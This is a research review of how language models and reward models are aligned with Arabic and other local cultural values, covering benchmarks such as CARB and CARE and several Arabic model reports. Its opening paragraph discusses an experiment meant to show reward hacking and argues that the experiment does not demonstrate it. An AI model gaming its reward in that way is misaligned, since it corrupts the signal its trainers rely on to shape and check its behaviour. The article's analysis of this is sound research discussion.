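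Zhang and colleagues tried to demonstrate reward hacking by training a Llama-based model with a small Qwen model as the judge. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then fell, both in training and on a separate test, while the answers became more random. They interpret this as reward hacking, but unstable training is a more likely explanation, because a model that had found a loophole would keep getting high rewards in training while doing worse on the separate test. Reward hacking remains a plausible danger, but this experiment does not demonstrate it.

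The language an answer is written in can affect its score, a surface effect that CARB cannot detect because it always compares answers to the same prompt. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), eight AI evaluators scored the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew versions tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian versions some of the lowest. In many languages, the evaluators could still rank two answers correctly more than 90% of the time. But with a single pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by as much as 43 percentage points. One reward model gave a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

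If a project trains only on Arabic prompts and answers, a bonus shared by all Arabic answers would cancel out, because training depends on differences between scores. The bonus becomes a problem if the model can raise its score by switching languages, or if developers use a fixed cut-off to filter harmful answers. A filter calibrated on English would let more harmful answers through in Arabic.

### Does a better CARB score lead to a better model?

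Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama-based model 17 times, with a different reward model each time, on 15,000 Arabic, Chinese and Spanish prompts. GPT-4o then graded the resulting models' answers on two sets of questions about different cultures, BLEnD and OMGEval. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in these grades. Their scores on *M-RewardBench*, a general test that Gureja, Miranda and colleagues adapted from English to 23 languages, accounted for less than 10%.

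The size of the contrast depends heavily on one reward model, which scored 66% on CARB but 31% on M-RewardBench, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Without that model, CARB is still the better predictor, but the general test, M-RewardBench, is no longer close to useless. Based on the published figures, M-RewardBench's share is then about 35% on BLEnD and 23% on OMGEval, compared with roughly two-thirds for CARB on both.

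A second experiment supports the same ranking. Four models each wrote 16 answers to every question, and 20 reward models each picked the best one. The rank correlation between the reward models' CARB scores and the quality of their picks ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, depending on the test and on which model wrote the answers. For M-RewardBench scores, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

This is a practical reason to test reward models on local material. Hong, Lee and colleagues, in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that reward models trained in English beat those trained in the target language by 3% to 4% on a multilingual version of the general test. That test uses translated questions about reasoning, safety and ordinary chat, which give a local reward model little chance to show an advantage, so the result doesn't show that local preference data is unnecessary.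 The evidence that CARB scores predict how finished models perform is also limited, because those models were tested mainly on cultural knowledge. Nobody checked whether a reward model with a higher CARB score produces a model whose moral advice suits its users better.

### Think-as-Locals: writing the criteria first

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make generative reward models attend to content. In their method, Think-as-Locals, the model first writes down the criteria that a person from the culture might use, with a weight and a justification for each. It then compares two answers against these criteria before naming the better one.

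The model learns to do this through reinforcement learning. For each pair it writes eight judgments, and training makes those that earn more than the group's average more likely. The reward has two parts:

- Correctness gives +1 if the final choice matches the label and −1 if it does not.
- Appropriateness measures how much the written criteria help the model reach the labeled choice. The researchers compare the log-probability of that choice after the criteria with its log-probability when the model answers straight away. If the criteria raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.

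The second part never compares the criteria with what local people care about. Any criteria that lead to the labeled answer earn the reward, including generic ones. In the paper's example, the question is whether guests in China usually arrive on time or slightly late. The untrained model chose "slightly late", and the trained one chose "on time", the labeled answer. The improvement here came from getting the fact right, since the trained model's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would suit a question about any country.

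Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, slightly above the 76.0% that the far larger Qwen3-235B scored in the same three languages. In Arabic, its score rose from 54.7% to 72.2%. When they repeated their editing experiment, the model's scores depended more on cultural content and less on surface features than before training.

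Much of the gain probably comes from the training data. Of the 34,652 training pairs, 15,459 were the researchers' own, set aside while they were building CARB, and 11,865 came from CARE, which contains native speakers' ratings. The model was therefore trained on items much like those in the test, including any stylistic differences between right and wrong answers. RM-R1, an earlier reward model of the same size that also reasons before judging, rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when Zhang and colleagues retrained it under comparable conditions. That leaves 3.3 points to attribute to what is new in Think-as-Locals. Testing the model on pairs that native speakers had written and judged independently would show how much of the improvement carries over to other data.

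The results for other base models were less impressive:

| Base model | CARB before | CARB after | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.0% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 49.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 65.8% |

Gemma, Llama and Mistral gained about as much on the general test as on CARB, which suggests that they became better judges overall, with no special improvement on culture. After the same training, the Llama version scored almost 29 points lower than the Qwen version on CARB. The base model evidently has a large effect on a reward model's ability, and newer research suggests that it also affects the values the scores reflect.

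### What a reward model inherits from its base

A reward model trained on local preference pairs usually starts from a foreign base model. AceGPT's, for example, was built from Ziya, a Chinese derivative of Llama. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the base model's values remain in the reward model. They gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score hundreds of one-word answers. They then compared the scores for two groups of words from psychology: agency words, about individual achievement ("freedom", "success"), and communion words, about relationships ("love", "family").

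Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma. The ten top-scoring words included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any instruction tuning. This supports Câmara's view that some of a model's opinions come from pretraining, at least for this contrast.

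The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. About 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even more towards communion, and their gap with the other two remained even with that many pairs. AceGPT's reward model had 24,000 pairs, only half of them in Arabic. If the same pattern holds for other values, a local data set of that size would leave much of the base model's original leanings in place.

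That is a big "if", because the experiment used English questions with one-word answers and trained models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. Preferring "freedom" to "love" is also very different from taking a position on divorce or filial duty, and pairs chosen to address such topics might change a model faster than general ones. However, other evidence points in the same direction. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance values in polite speech and found that the base model and its pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method.

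Telling a reward model whose views to adopt may not help. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven classifier reward models matched the opinions of American social groups. The models matched some groups better than others, and the order of the groups was similar across models. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not correct the unevenness. Generative reward models may follow such prompts better because they are trained to follow instructions.

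*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of local retraining. It used ratings from people in seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. A general reward model agreed with these people's choices between two answers 58.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining brought small gains. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country's ratings raised agreement to 62.1%, and the paper's best method raised it to 63.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning also left most of the general model's disagreements with local people in place, matching their choices on only 27% of the pairs where the general model had not.

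Training only on those disagreements raised that figure to 63%, but overall agreement fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The models had apparently learned to reverse the general model's judgments, including the many that local people shared. Oh and colleagues' best method therefore gives less weight to pairs on which the general model strongly favored the answer that local people rejected, partly because such ratings are more likely to be mistakes. Some of these ratings will be mistakes, but others may reflect the points on which a country differs most from the people whose preferences shaped the general model. The method reduces the influence of both.

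## How did later Arabic models bring in local values?

Developers after AceGPT added local judgments at different points in training. In 2024 Liang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on AceGPT, rewrote pretraining text for their LLaMA3-Tamed models. *CamelEval* (Qian, Alqurishi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Juhaina, for which the Saudi technology company Elm had annotators choose between answers. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2025) describes how models from Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI learned from answers that people had checked. *Command R7B Arabic* (Alnumay, Barbet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Canadian company Cohere left most of the judging to AI. The newest report, *Jais 3* (2026), covers six models from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and two companies.

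| Model | Base model | Who judged | How the judgments entered training | Do the main results isolate their effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-Tamed (2024) | Llama 3 | GPT-4, under the researchers' guidelines | Rewritten pretraining text | Yes, but on harmlessness and helpfulness |
| Juhaina (2024) | Gemma 2 | Annotators, with checks by native speakers | Preference pairs | No |
| ALLaM (2025) | Llama 2; some versions from scratch | Testers and human reviewers | Preference pairs | No |
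| Command R7B Arabic (2025) | Cohere's own Command R7B | A reward model and LLM judges | Filtered examples and preference pairs | No |
| Jais 3 (2026) | K2 Horizon, from the same university | Mostly Google's and Alibaba's models | Fine-tuning examples | No |

### Rewriting the pretraining text

Liang and colleagues call their method native alignment, as opposed to "post-alignment", which takes place after pretraining. They argue that a model acquires most of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later stages mostly teach it how to present them. It would then be better to remove unwanted content before the model learns from it. For English, a developer can simply discard such text. Arabic text is scarcer, so they chose to repair it:

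1. They removed duplicates from a public collection of Arabic web text.
2. They gave GPT-4 a set of guidelines and had it rewrite 10,000 samples.
3. They trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, on the originals and GPT-4's rewrites, so that it could do the same job cheaply.
4. The small model rewrote 10 billion tokens. In the researchers' experience, this yields about 8.6 billion tokens of usable text.
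5. They trained Llama 3 (8B and 70B) on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages, and then on the rewritten Arabic.

Even with a small model, rewriting took a lot of compute. It ran for 48 hours, and the project had 2,048 GPUs. If the rewriting used all of them, it took about 98,000 GPU-hours, more than SEA-LION needed for its whole adaptation of Llama.

The researchers set the guidelines themselves, and the paper credits four of them with the prompts. The stated aims were to fix formatting, to keep the text fair and away from controversy, to remove hateful, violent or religiously taboo content, and to preserve knowledge. The GPT-4 instruction printed in the paper is narrower. Five of its six criteria concern grammar, consistency, stray web content and the formatting of formulas and code. The sixth tells GPT-4 to exclude anything "illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic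 contexts", which left an American model to determine what qualified, as with AceGPT's preference data.

This method mainly removes content. A model trained on text without insults to religion may be less likely to produce them, but that doesn't teach it what an Egyptian or an Omani would advise a friend to do. Steering text away from controversy could even remove the passages in which Arabic writers argue about divorce or dress, which are good evidence of what people in the region think.

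Liang and colleagues tested the rewriting separately. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 12 billion tokens of original text and another on the same amount of rewritten text, then fine-tuned both on the same 50,000 Arabic examples. They translated 700 prompts written to provoke offensive replies into Arabic and used GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers. The copy trained on rewritten text did better on both harmlessness and helpfulness. A third copy, trained on the original text and then on the rewritten text, did best, though its training also included more text.

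The experiment is good evidence that rewriting makes a safer and more useful Arabic assistant. It provides little evidence about Arab values, because GPT-4's instructions for judging harm mention aggression, discrimination and misinformation, but nothing specific to the region. Part of the benefit also comes from better writing. When the team rewrote English web text in the same way and trained a very small Qwen model on it, the model scored 30.7% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 27.7% when trained on the original text.

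The paper also compares native alignment with DPO, using an Arabic preference data set. These are scores from the comparison, in which the models saw no solved examples:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | ACVA (clean set) | ArabicMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.56% | 41.65% |
| SFT and DPO | 60.11% | 39.78% |
| Native alignment and SFT | 66.64% | 41.13% |
| Native alignment, SFT and DPO | 68.24% | 39.58% |

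Native alignment raised the ACVA score by 11 points, while DPO raised it by fewer than 5. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that native alignment improves cultural alignment, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because the two methods used very different amounts of data. In addition, only the natively aligned model had trained on the 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The size of the gain depends on how the researchers tested the models. When they tested them before SFT and included solved examples, the natively aligned 8B model scored 80.17%, less than 3 points above plain Llama 3. The 70B model's score on the same test fell by about a point. Most of the 11-point gain therefore probably reflects how well the fine-tuned models answered without examples, as with AceGPT's 7B model, rather than what they knew or valued.

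### Answers that people chose or corrected

ALLaM's developers trained Llama 2 further on Arabic and English, and trained some versions from scratch. Half of their 540 billion Arabic tokens were machine translations of English text. After SFT, the models were terse and had few guardrails, so the team added preference training with DPO.

The prompts came from early testers and from a hand-picked set on topics including Middle Eastern culture, religions, ethical dilemmas, human rights and illegal activities. If a tester had approved an answer, it became the chosen one. Otherwise, a model wrote an answer and a person verified it. Bari and colleagues preferred this to large-scale judging by AI, and accepted a smaller data set so that people could review and edit all of it. They collected 25,854 samples in the two languages. They then expanded the set to 245,000 pairs by generating ten more answers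 from the model for each prompt and treating them as rejected.

People checked the chosen answers but not whether the rejected ones were worse. Bari and colleagues reasoned that the chosen answers were good enough to win almost every time. They may be right, but a reviewed answer can be better than a raw one in many ways, and DPO trains the model on all of them. The chosen answers were probably also longer, since the models had been terse. The model could learn to write longer answers from a pair about inheritance or mixed company as easily as it could learn a local norm. Bari and colleagues don't say in the main text how many of the samples dealt with culture, or who the testers were.

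The main results compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of over a trillion tokens of pretraining. ALLaM scored between 78.6% and 81.0% on ACVA at all four sizes, and the unadapted Llama 3 8B scored 75.2%. In a separate test, people compared ALLaM's answers with other models' on 70 questions, ten of them about ethics. Their instructions defined a good answer as coherent, grammatical, reasonable, in the right language, and free of toxicity and bias, but did not mention whether it suited an Arab reader. The team compared two versions of its SFT data in a controlled test, so it could have tested the preference pairs in a similar way.

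Elm's Juhaina is a clearer case of human feedback. Annotators wrote prompts from documents sorted by subject, then marked which of two model answers they preferred. Native Arabic speakers checked the data for accuracy and cultural relevance. The final set had about 40,000 rows, divided equally among the subject categories. This keeps any one subject from dominating, but it gives the sciences as much weight as the subjects on which cultures differ.

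Qian and colleagues trained on these preferences with a relative of DPO called ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). It needs no copy of the starting model, which saves memory. Its loss has two terms:

loss = −log p(chosen) − λ × log σ(log-odds of chosen − log-odds of rejected)

Here p is an answer's average probability per token, its odds are p/(1 − p), and λ is a weight that the developer sets. Suppose p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one. The first term is 0.69. The odds are 1 and 0.67, so σ gives 0.6, and with λ at 0.1 the second term adds only 0.05. The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, as in SFT. The paper doesn't compare Juhaina with and without this stage, and even that comparison would mix the effect of the annotators' preferences with the effect of more training on good Arabic answers.

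It relies instead on CamelEval, a test in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Juhaina won 98.5% of comparisons on 805 prompts that GPT-4 had written from Arabic material and annotators had reviewed. But Alibaba's much larger Qwen2-72B, a general multilingual model, won 95.8%, so a model evidently doesn't need training in Arab values to do well. The choice of subjects explains this, since physics is the largest of the 19, with 66 prompts, while history has two and religion is not listed. Qian and colleagues also note that an LLM judge may favor longer answers.

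ACVA gave nearly the opposite result. Silma, another Arabic model derived from Gemma 2, scored 78.9% on it, while Juhaina scored only 61.8%. On the same 805 CamelEval prompts, Silma won just 30.6% of comparisons with the model it came from. Both tests were meant to measure fit with Arab culture, but at least one must mostly measure something else.

### Judging by machine in Command R7B Arabic

Cohere, a foreign company, adapted its own multilingual model for Arab customers, whereas the other projects involved an Arab institution. Annotators translated a set of checkable English instructions, such as writing at least 300 words, into Arabic. They added two suited to Arabic, including one that asks for a given number of diacritics (the marks that show short vowels and other features of pronunciation). Models then generated more prompts of this kind and answers to them.

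A reward model scored the answers, and a panel of LLM judges rated how natural the Arabic was. For preference pairs, Alnumay and colleagues picked the answers with the largest difference in reward. Like AceGPT's filter, this favors clear-cut pairs over those that differ only in tact. They don't describe the reward model's training or test how well its scores reflect Arab norms.

The model then went through two rounds of DPO. The first used general preference data to make conversation more fluent, and the second added reasoning and mathematics problems in Arabic. Neither set was about values. In line with these aims, the finished model gained 11.2 points over its base on following instructions in Arabic, from 57.8% to 69.0%, but only 0.7 points on the test that the paper labels cultural knowledge. That label overstates how much the test measures culture, since it consists largely of exam questions,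 reading comprehension and judging whether a review is positive.

### What has replaced these models

The reports on these four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the four. Recent Arabic families include Falcon-H1-Arabic, Qatar's Fanar 2.0, and Jais 2, which was trained from scratch. General models have improved at least as much. The Jais team ran a 7B version of ALLaM and Google's Gemma 4 12B on ten tests of Arabic domain knowledge, covering subjects such as Islam, food, poetry and grammar. Gemma, which is somewhat larger and not built specifically for Arabic, scored higher on eight. On ArabCulture, a set of questions about everyday customs in 13 countries, Gemma scored 87.0% and ALLaM 77.7%.

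Teaching a model facts about the region is therefore less useful today, so the case for local training depends more on whether it can change how the model answers by default.

### Jais 3: a local base and foreign teachers

Jais 3 builds on K2 Horizon, which the university's own Institute of Foundation Models developed, rather than on a foreign base. Its six models range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The team trained K2 Horizon further on 201.5 billion tokens, about three-quarters of them chosen to improve its Arabic, and then carried out SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

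The preference stage was used to reduce repetition and has nothing to do with values. Models that reason at length sometimes repeat a passage until they reach their length limit. The team had each model answer public prompts and used a program to find the token at which a loop began. That token became the rejected choice, and other tokens to which the model had assigned a high probability at the same point became the chosen ones, so neither a person nor an AI judge had to decide which answer was better. The team trained each model on roughly 11,000 of these cases, and the average share of looping answers fell from 13.8% to 1.2%.

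The reinforcement learning rewards only skills that a program can check: following instructions, mathematics, code, Arabic grammar and adding diacritics. Some of the instruction-following prompts ask about religion or food, but the reward depends on things like how many times a certain letter appears, with deductions for faults such as repetition or the wrong script, so an answer with bad advice about fasting could earn full marks. Many of the grammar exercises use verses from the Qur'an, but only to test grammar. In a trial with the 3.7B model, this stage changed scores on three tests of Arab culture by about a point in either direction, which is within the noise.

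Local content enters through SFT instead. The largest cultural set has 1.37 million questions and answers about the 22 Arab League states, on topics such as food, religion and customs. Google's Gemma 4 wrote them, and Gemma and a Qwen model checked the facts, using Arabic Wikipedia for the topics most prone to error. The set covers cultural knowledge, on which the teacher model, Gemma 4, still outscores the student model, Jais 3. On Alyah, a test of Emirati culture and dialect, Gemma 4 31B scored 88.4% and the 32B version of Jais 3 scored 83.0%.

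A much smaller set of examples relates more closely to values. The team took 1,761 prompts about Islam and the United Arab Emirates that an earlier Jais model had answered unsafely or inaccurately, and generated twelve variants of each. Some were hostile rewordings that the model should refuse, and others were harmless questions on the same topic that it should answer. At first a single AI judge approved only 38.9% of the responses, so the team switched to keeping a response only if two judges from different model families approved it. This produced about 15,600 examples, or 0.03% of the SFT tokens. Another 600 or so examples teach facts about the country's leadership. The local norms in these sets concern what is too sensitive to say, and the developers chose the topics, so the sets are better evidence of what an institution in Abu Dhabi considers acceptable than of what Arabic speakers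 prefer.

A local base model doesn't remove foreign influence either. The team searched the K2 Horizon training data it planned to reuse and found 27,120 records in which the assistant identified itself as another company's model, usually ChatGPT. It deleted these and several hundred thousand other records that mentioned such names. The remaining machine-written text may still share attitudes with the models that produced it.

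All six Jais 3 models refuse more than 92% of the harmful prompts in AraSafe, an Arabic safety test, and five exceed 98% on topics that are sensitive in the region. AraSafe tests behavior, so it is more relevant to values than a quiz about customs. But the team did not report results for a version trained without the regional examples, so it is unknown how much those examples contributed.

### How much the builders disclose

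The main results in the five reports are not enough to tell whether local preferences changed a model's values. Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of their rewriting, but they measured general safety and helpfulness rather than values. The Jais team published careful before-and-after results for its preference stage and its reinforcement learning, but neither involves a cultural judgment. The other three reports compare finished models, whose gains could also come from better Arabic, longer answers or closer attention to instructions. The older AceGPT paper disclosed more than these three because it compared its models with and without the preference stage.

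Jais 3 allows a better test because its developers released the weights from every stage of training. Anyone can ask the models about marriage, religion or family before and after SFT and compare the answers with what people in the region say. Measuring how much of any change came from the cultural examples would still require training a second version without them.

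## Do native speakers' judgments improve a foreign model's answers?

The developers of ALLaM and Juhaina collected people's judgments, but their main results don't show what those judgments contributed. Guo and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Sony, tried to measure this for small open models. Their collection, CARE, contains 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with roughly 31,700 answers that native speakers rated. They compared four models before and after training on these ratings, and also tried several other kinds of training data.

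### Who made the judgments

Most of CARE's questions come from existing collections. The researchers kept only the entries about culture from Aya, a large set of questions and answers that people wrote in many languages. In Arabic, this left 457 of 14,210 entries. Questions about social norms and everyday common sense were especially scarce, so native speakers who had lived abroad searched social media for posts about culture shock and wrote about 650 new ones. One asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the trailers start or when the film does.

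People seldom write down norms and common sense for their compatriots. When the researchers searched the web for answers to the questions on these topics, English searches found better pages than local-language searches, perhaps because foreigners are the ones who need to ask. This is a good reason to consult native speakers instead of just collecting more local text.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators made the main ratings. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students, and the Japanese ones were employees with degrees and experience abroad. They scored answers from nine models out of 10 for how well each answer suited the culture. As a check, another four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese annotators each rated the answers to 75 questions. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese, where 1 is perfect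 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The choice of models and questions made agreement easier. The nine models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, so many of the answers probably differed plainly in quality. The researchers also left out highly sensitive topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are exaggerated. One of the opinion questions they kept is whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the model answer is that some do and many don't. The agreement figures therefore show that a few people can judge what is widely accepted in their culture, but not that two students could speak for Arabs on divorce or religious duty.

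Being a native speaker also helped more with some questions than with others. Without looking anything up, annotators knew the answers to 87% to 100% of the questions on norms and common sense, but only 20% of the Arabic questions on literacy, such as proverbs, and 17% of the Japanese questions on cultural entities. For questions that native speakers have to look up, a careful foreigner with good reference works might judge nearly as well.

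### From ratings to preference pairs

Each question yielded one preference pair, made of its highest- and lowest-rated answers. If the ratings were 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, only the answers rated 9 and 2 would be used. The size of the gap would not matter, because DPO would treat a pair rated 7 and 6 the same way as a pair rated 9 and 2.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers makes the labels reliable, since few annotators would reverse a 9 and a 2. But, as with ALLaM's pairs, answers that far apart usually differ in much more than cultural fit. One advantage over AceGPT's pairs is that the chosen answer can come from a much stronger model, so it can be better than anything the model in training would have written.

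For each language, the researchers set aside 150 test questions, 30 of each type. They trained each model separately for each language on the remaining 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions, some of which concern other countries.

### What the ratings changed

GPT-4o graded the models' answers from 1 to 10 against a person's reference answer, and its grades had a correlation of 0.93 with native speakers'. These are the average scores before and after DPO:

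| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 → 5.85 | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 → 5.06 | 7.29 → 7.61 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 → 3.87 | 3.78 → 4.89 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 → 2.39 | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve scores rose, though with only 150 questions, a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points could be chance. Llama gained the most, with a rise of more than one point in Chinese. Mistral hardly changed except for a small gain in Arabic. The training did not noticeably harm Llama's general abilities. Most of the models also improved on two outside tests of cultural knowledge, except on the Arabic part of one.

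Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training works only if the model already has some basic knowledge of the culture. If so, the pairs teach a model to choose the most fitting of the answers it can already produce, and a model that can't produce a fitting answer gains little. Mistral's score on Chinese entities, for example, fell from 3.03 to 2.43 after training.

The gains by question type support this explanation. Averaged over the four models and three languages, scores rose by about 0.6 points on common sense and 0.5 on opinions, but by only 0.3 on entities and 0.2 on literacy. A model can work out a sensible answer about everyday life from what it knows, but it has to have learned what a proverb means. Scores on norms, the type closest to values, rose by about 0.4.

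The researchers also say that stronger models benefited more, but this fits the table less well. In Chinese, Llama started barely ahead of Mistral and gained over ten times as much. If the explanation is right, Llama already had a good deal of knowledge about China that its ordinary answers did not show, so a low starting score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

Prompting sometimes raised scores as much as training did. When the researchers told the untuned Qwen model that it was a native Chinese person familiar with the culture, its Chinese score rose from 7.29 to 7.94, higher than the 7.61 it reached through DPO with an ordinary prompt. But the same kind of instruction lowered Gemma's Arabic score to 4.07 and raised Llama's Chinese score only to 4.09. Training was more dependable, and it doesn't require users to say where they come from.

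### Does the data have to be native, and about culture?

To find out whether any preference data would have done as well, Guo and colleagues trained the same models on general collections. UltraFeedback consists of English answers ranked by GPT-4, which others had translated into Arabic and Chinese. HelpSteer3 contains people's judgments of answers to general prompts originally written in several languages, including Chinese. The table compares these with three ways of using CARE:

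| Training | Gemma 2, Arabic | Llama 3.1, Arabic | Gemma 2, Chinese | Llama 3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.33 | 3.30 | 6.49 | 3.78 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 5.77 | 3.88 | 6.38 | 4.16 |
| DPO on HelpSteer3 | not tested | not tested | 6.13 | 3.28 |
| SFT on CARE's reference answers | 5.46 | 3.44 | 6.44 | 3.81 |
| MAPO on CARE's questions | 5.76 | 4.11 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| DPO on CARE | 5.85 | 3.87 | 6.90 | 4.89 |

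CARE usually did better than the general data, and with fewer pairs. In Japanese, a translated collection called OpenOrca had 17 times as many pairs as CARE, yet it left all four models slightly or clearly worse. The exception was Arabic, where UltraFeedback matched CARE on Llama (3.88 against 3.87) and gave Gemma more than four-fifths of the gain it got from CARE. UltraFeedback had about three times as many Arabic pairs, but translated pairs ranked by GPT-4 cost much less than native speakers' ratings. Much of what Llama learned from CARE's Arabic data was probably how to give better answers in Arabic on any subject.

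People also judged the Chinese pairs in HelpSteer3, but training on them lowered the Chinese scores of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Human judgment alone evidently isn't enough, and the subject of the questions seems to matter more. Guo and colleagues did not test this directly by having an AI model judge CARE's own answers and then training on its choices. AI judges might have picked many of the same pairs, since GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with native speakers' when it had a reference answer.

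MAPO comes closest to such a test. In this method, the model being trained writes several answers, and a small translation model scores how well its answers in different languages agree. These scores determine which answers to prefer, so no person judges the answers. MAPO beat DPO on CARE for Llama in Arabic and Japanese, came within 0.14 points in Chinese, and did about as well on Qwen in Chinese. It lowered Gemma's Chinese score, so it can't replace native ratings in general. But where it worked, the improvement must have come from the model making better use of what it had already learned, not from native speakers' preferences.

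SFT on the same questions gave smaller gains and sharply lowered some scores. Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40, and Gemma's Japanese score from 5.09 to 3.49. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences are more useful than example answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because SFT used the reference answers that people had written, while DPO used the highest-rated answers, most of which presumably came from strong models. The SFT runs also used learning rates at least 14 times as high, and so changed the models more. Running SFT on the highest-rated answers would have been fairer.

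In another trial, the researchers trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs that were all about the local culture, all about foreign cultures, or half of each. The mixture gave the best scores on local questions, and foreign pairs alone gave the worst. The paper reports improvements from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, but it attributes them in one place to adding foreign pairs to local ones and in another to using local pairs instead of foreign ones. If the second account is right, foreign pairs alone raised Llama's Chinese score from 3.78 to 4.69, which is most of the gain that the full Chinese set produced, but they would have lowered its Arabic score. Variety seems to help under either account. Liang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of 22 Arab countries, likewise found that CARE mixed with their own pairs beat CARE alone on English cultural questions.

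### Japanese text did more than Japanese ratings

If preference training mostly draws out knowledge, supplying more knowledge first should raise scores further. Guo and colleagues tested this with Swallow, a family of foreign models that other researchers had adapted to Japanese. They trained both the original models and the Swallow versions on CARE's Japanese pairs:

| Model | Original | Original with CARE | Swallow version | Swallow version with CARE | Larger original model |
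|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 | 5.82 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 | 5.85 (27B) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.06 (8x7B) |

CARE alone raised Llama's score by 0.48. The Swallow adaptation raised it by 3.06, and CARE then added another 0.32. Most of the improvement came from the Swallow adaptation, before any training on preferences. Continued pretraining on Japanese text probably produced most of that gain, but not all of it, since the Swallow developers also trained their models to follow instructions in Japanese.

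The adaptation also changed CARE's effect. CARE lowered Llama's Japanese literacy score from 1.97 to 1.67 before the adaptation but raised it from 4.63 to 5.40 afterwards. Mistral gained almost nothing from CARE before the Swallow adaptation and 0.40 after it. Both results are what one would expect if a model needs relevant knowledge to benefit from preference data. Overall, however, Gemma and Llama gained less from CARE after the adaptation than before it, possibly because the Japanese instruction training had already taught them some of the same things.

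With both stages, the 8B Llama slightly outscored a 70B Llama that had neither, and it is much cheaper to run. But the Swallow version of the 70B model scored higher, at 7.30, and two leading general models of the time did better still without any local tuning, with GPT-4o scoring 8.27 and China's DeepSeek-V3 8.45. In Arabic, the untuned 27B Gemma scored 6.44, well above the 9B version's 5.85 with CARE. An institution that can afford to run a larger model may gain more from doing so than from a few hundred preference pairs, at least on questions like these, which mostly have a right answer.

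### IndoPref and the limits of native judgment

Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) built *IndoPref*, a set of 4,099 preference pairs in Indonesian, a language with over 200 million speakers. They gathered 522 prompts, had five models answer each, and asked two groups of native speakers to rate the answers for relevance and fluency and pick the best. The two groups agreed almost perfectly on relevance (an alpha of 0.965) and strongly on fluency (0.862).

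These pairs come from native speakers but don't focus much on culture. The ten categories include mathematics, coding, logic and summarization, and neither criterion covers whether an answer suits Indonesian manners or beliefs. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds. Indonesia has hundreds of local languages and several large religions, so settling questions of value would require a much broader group.

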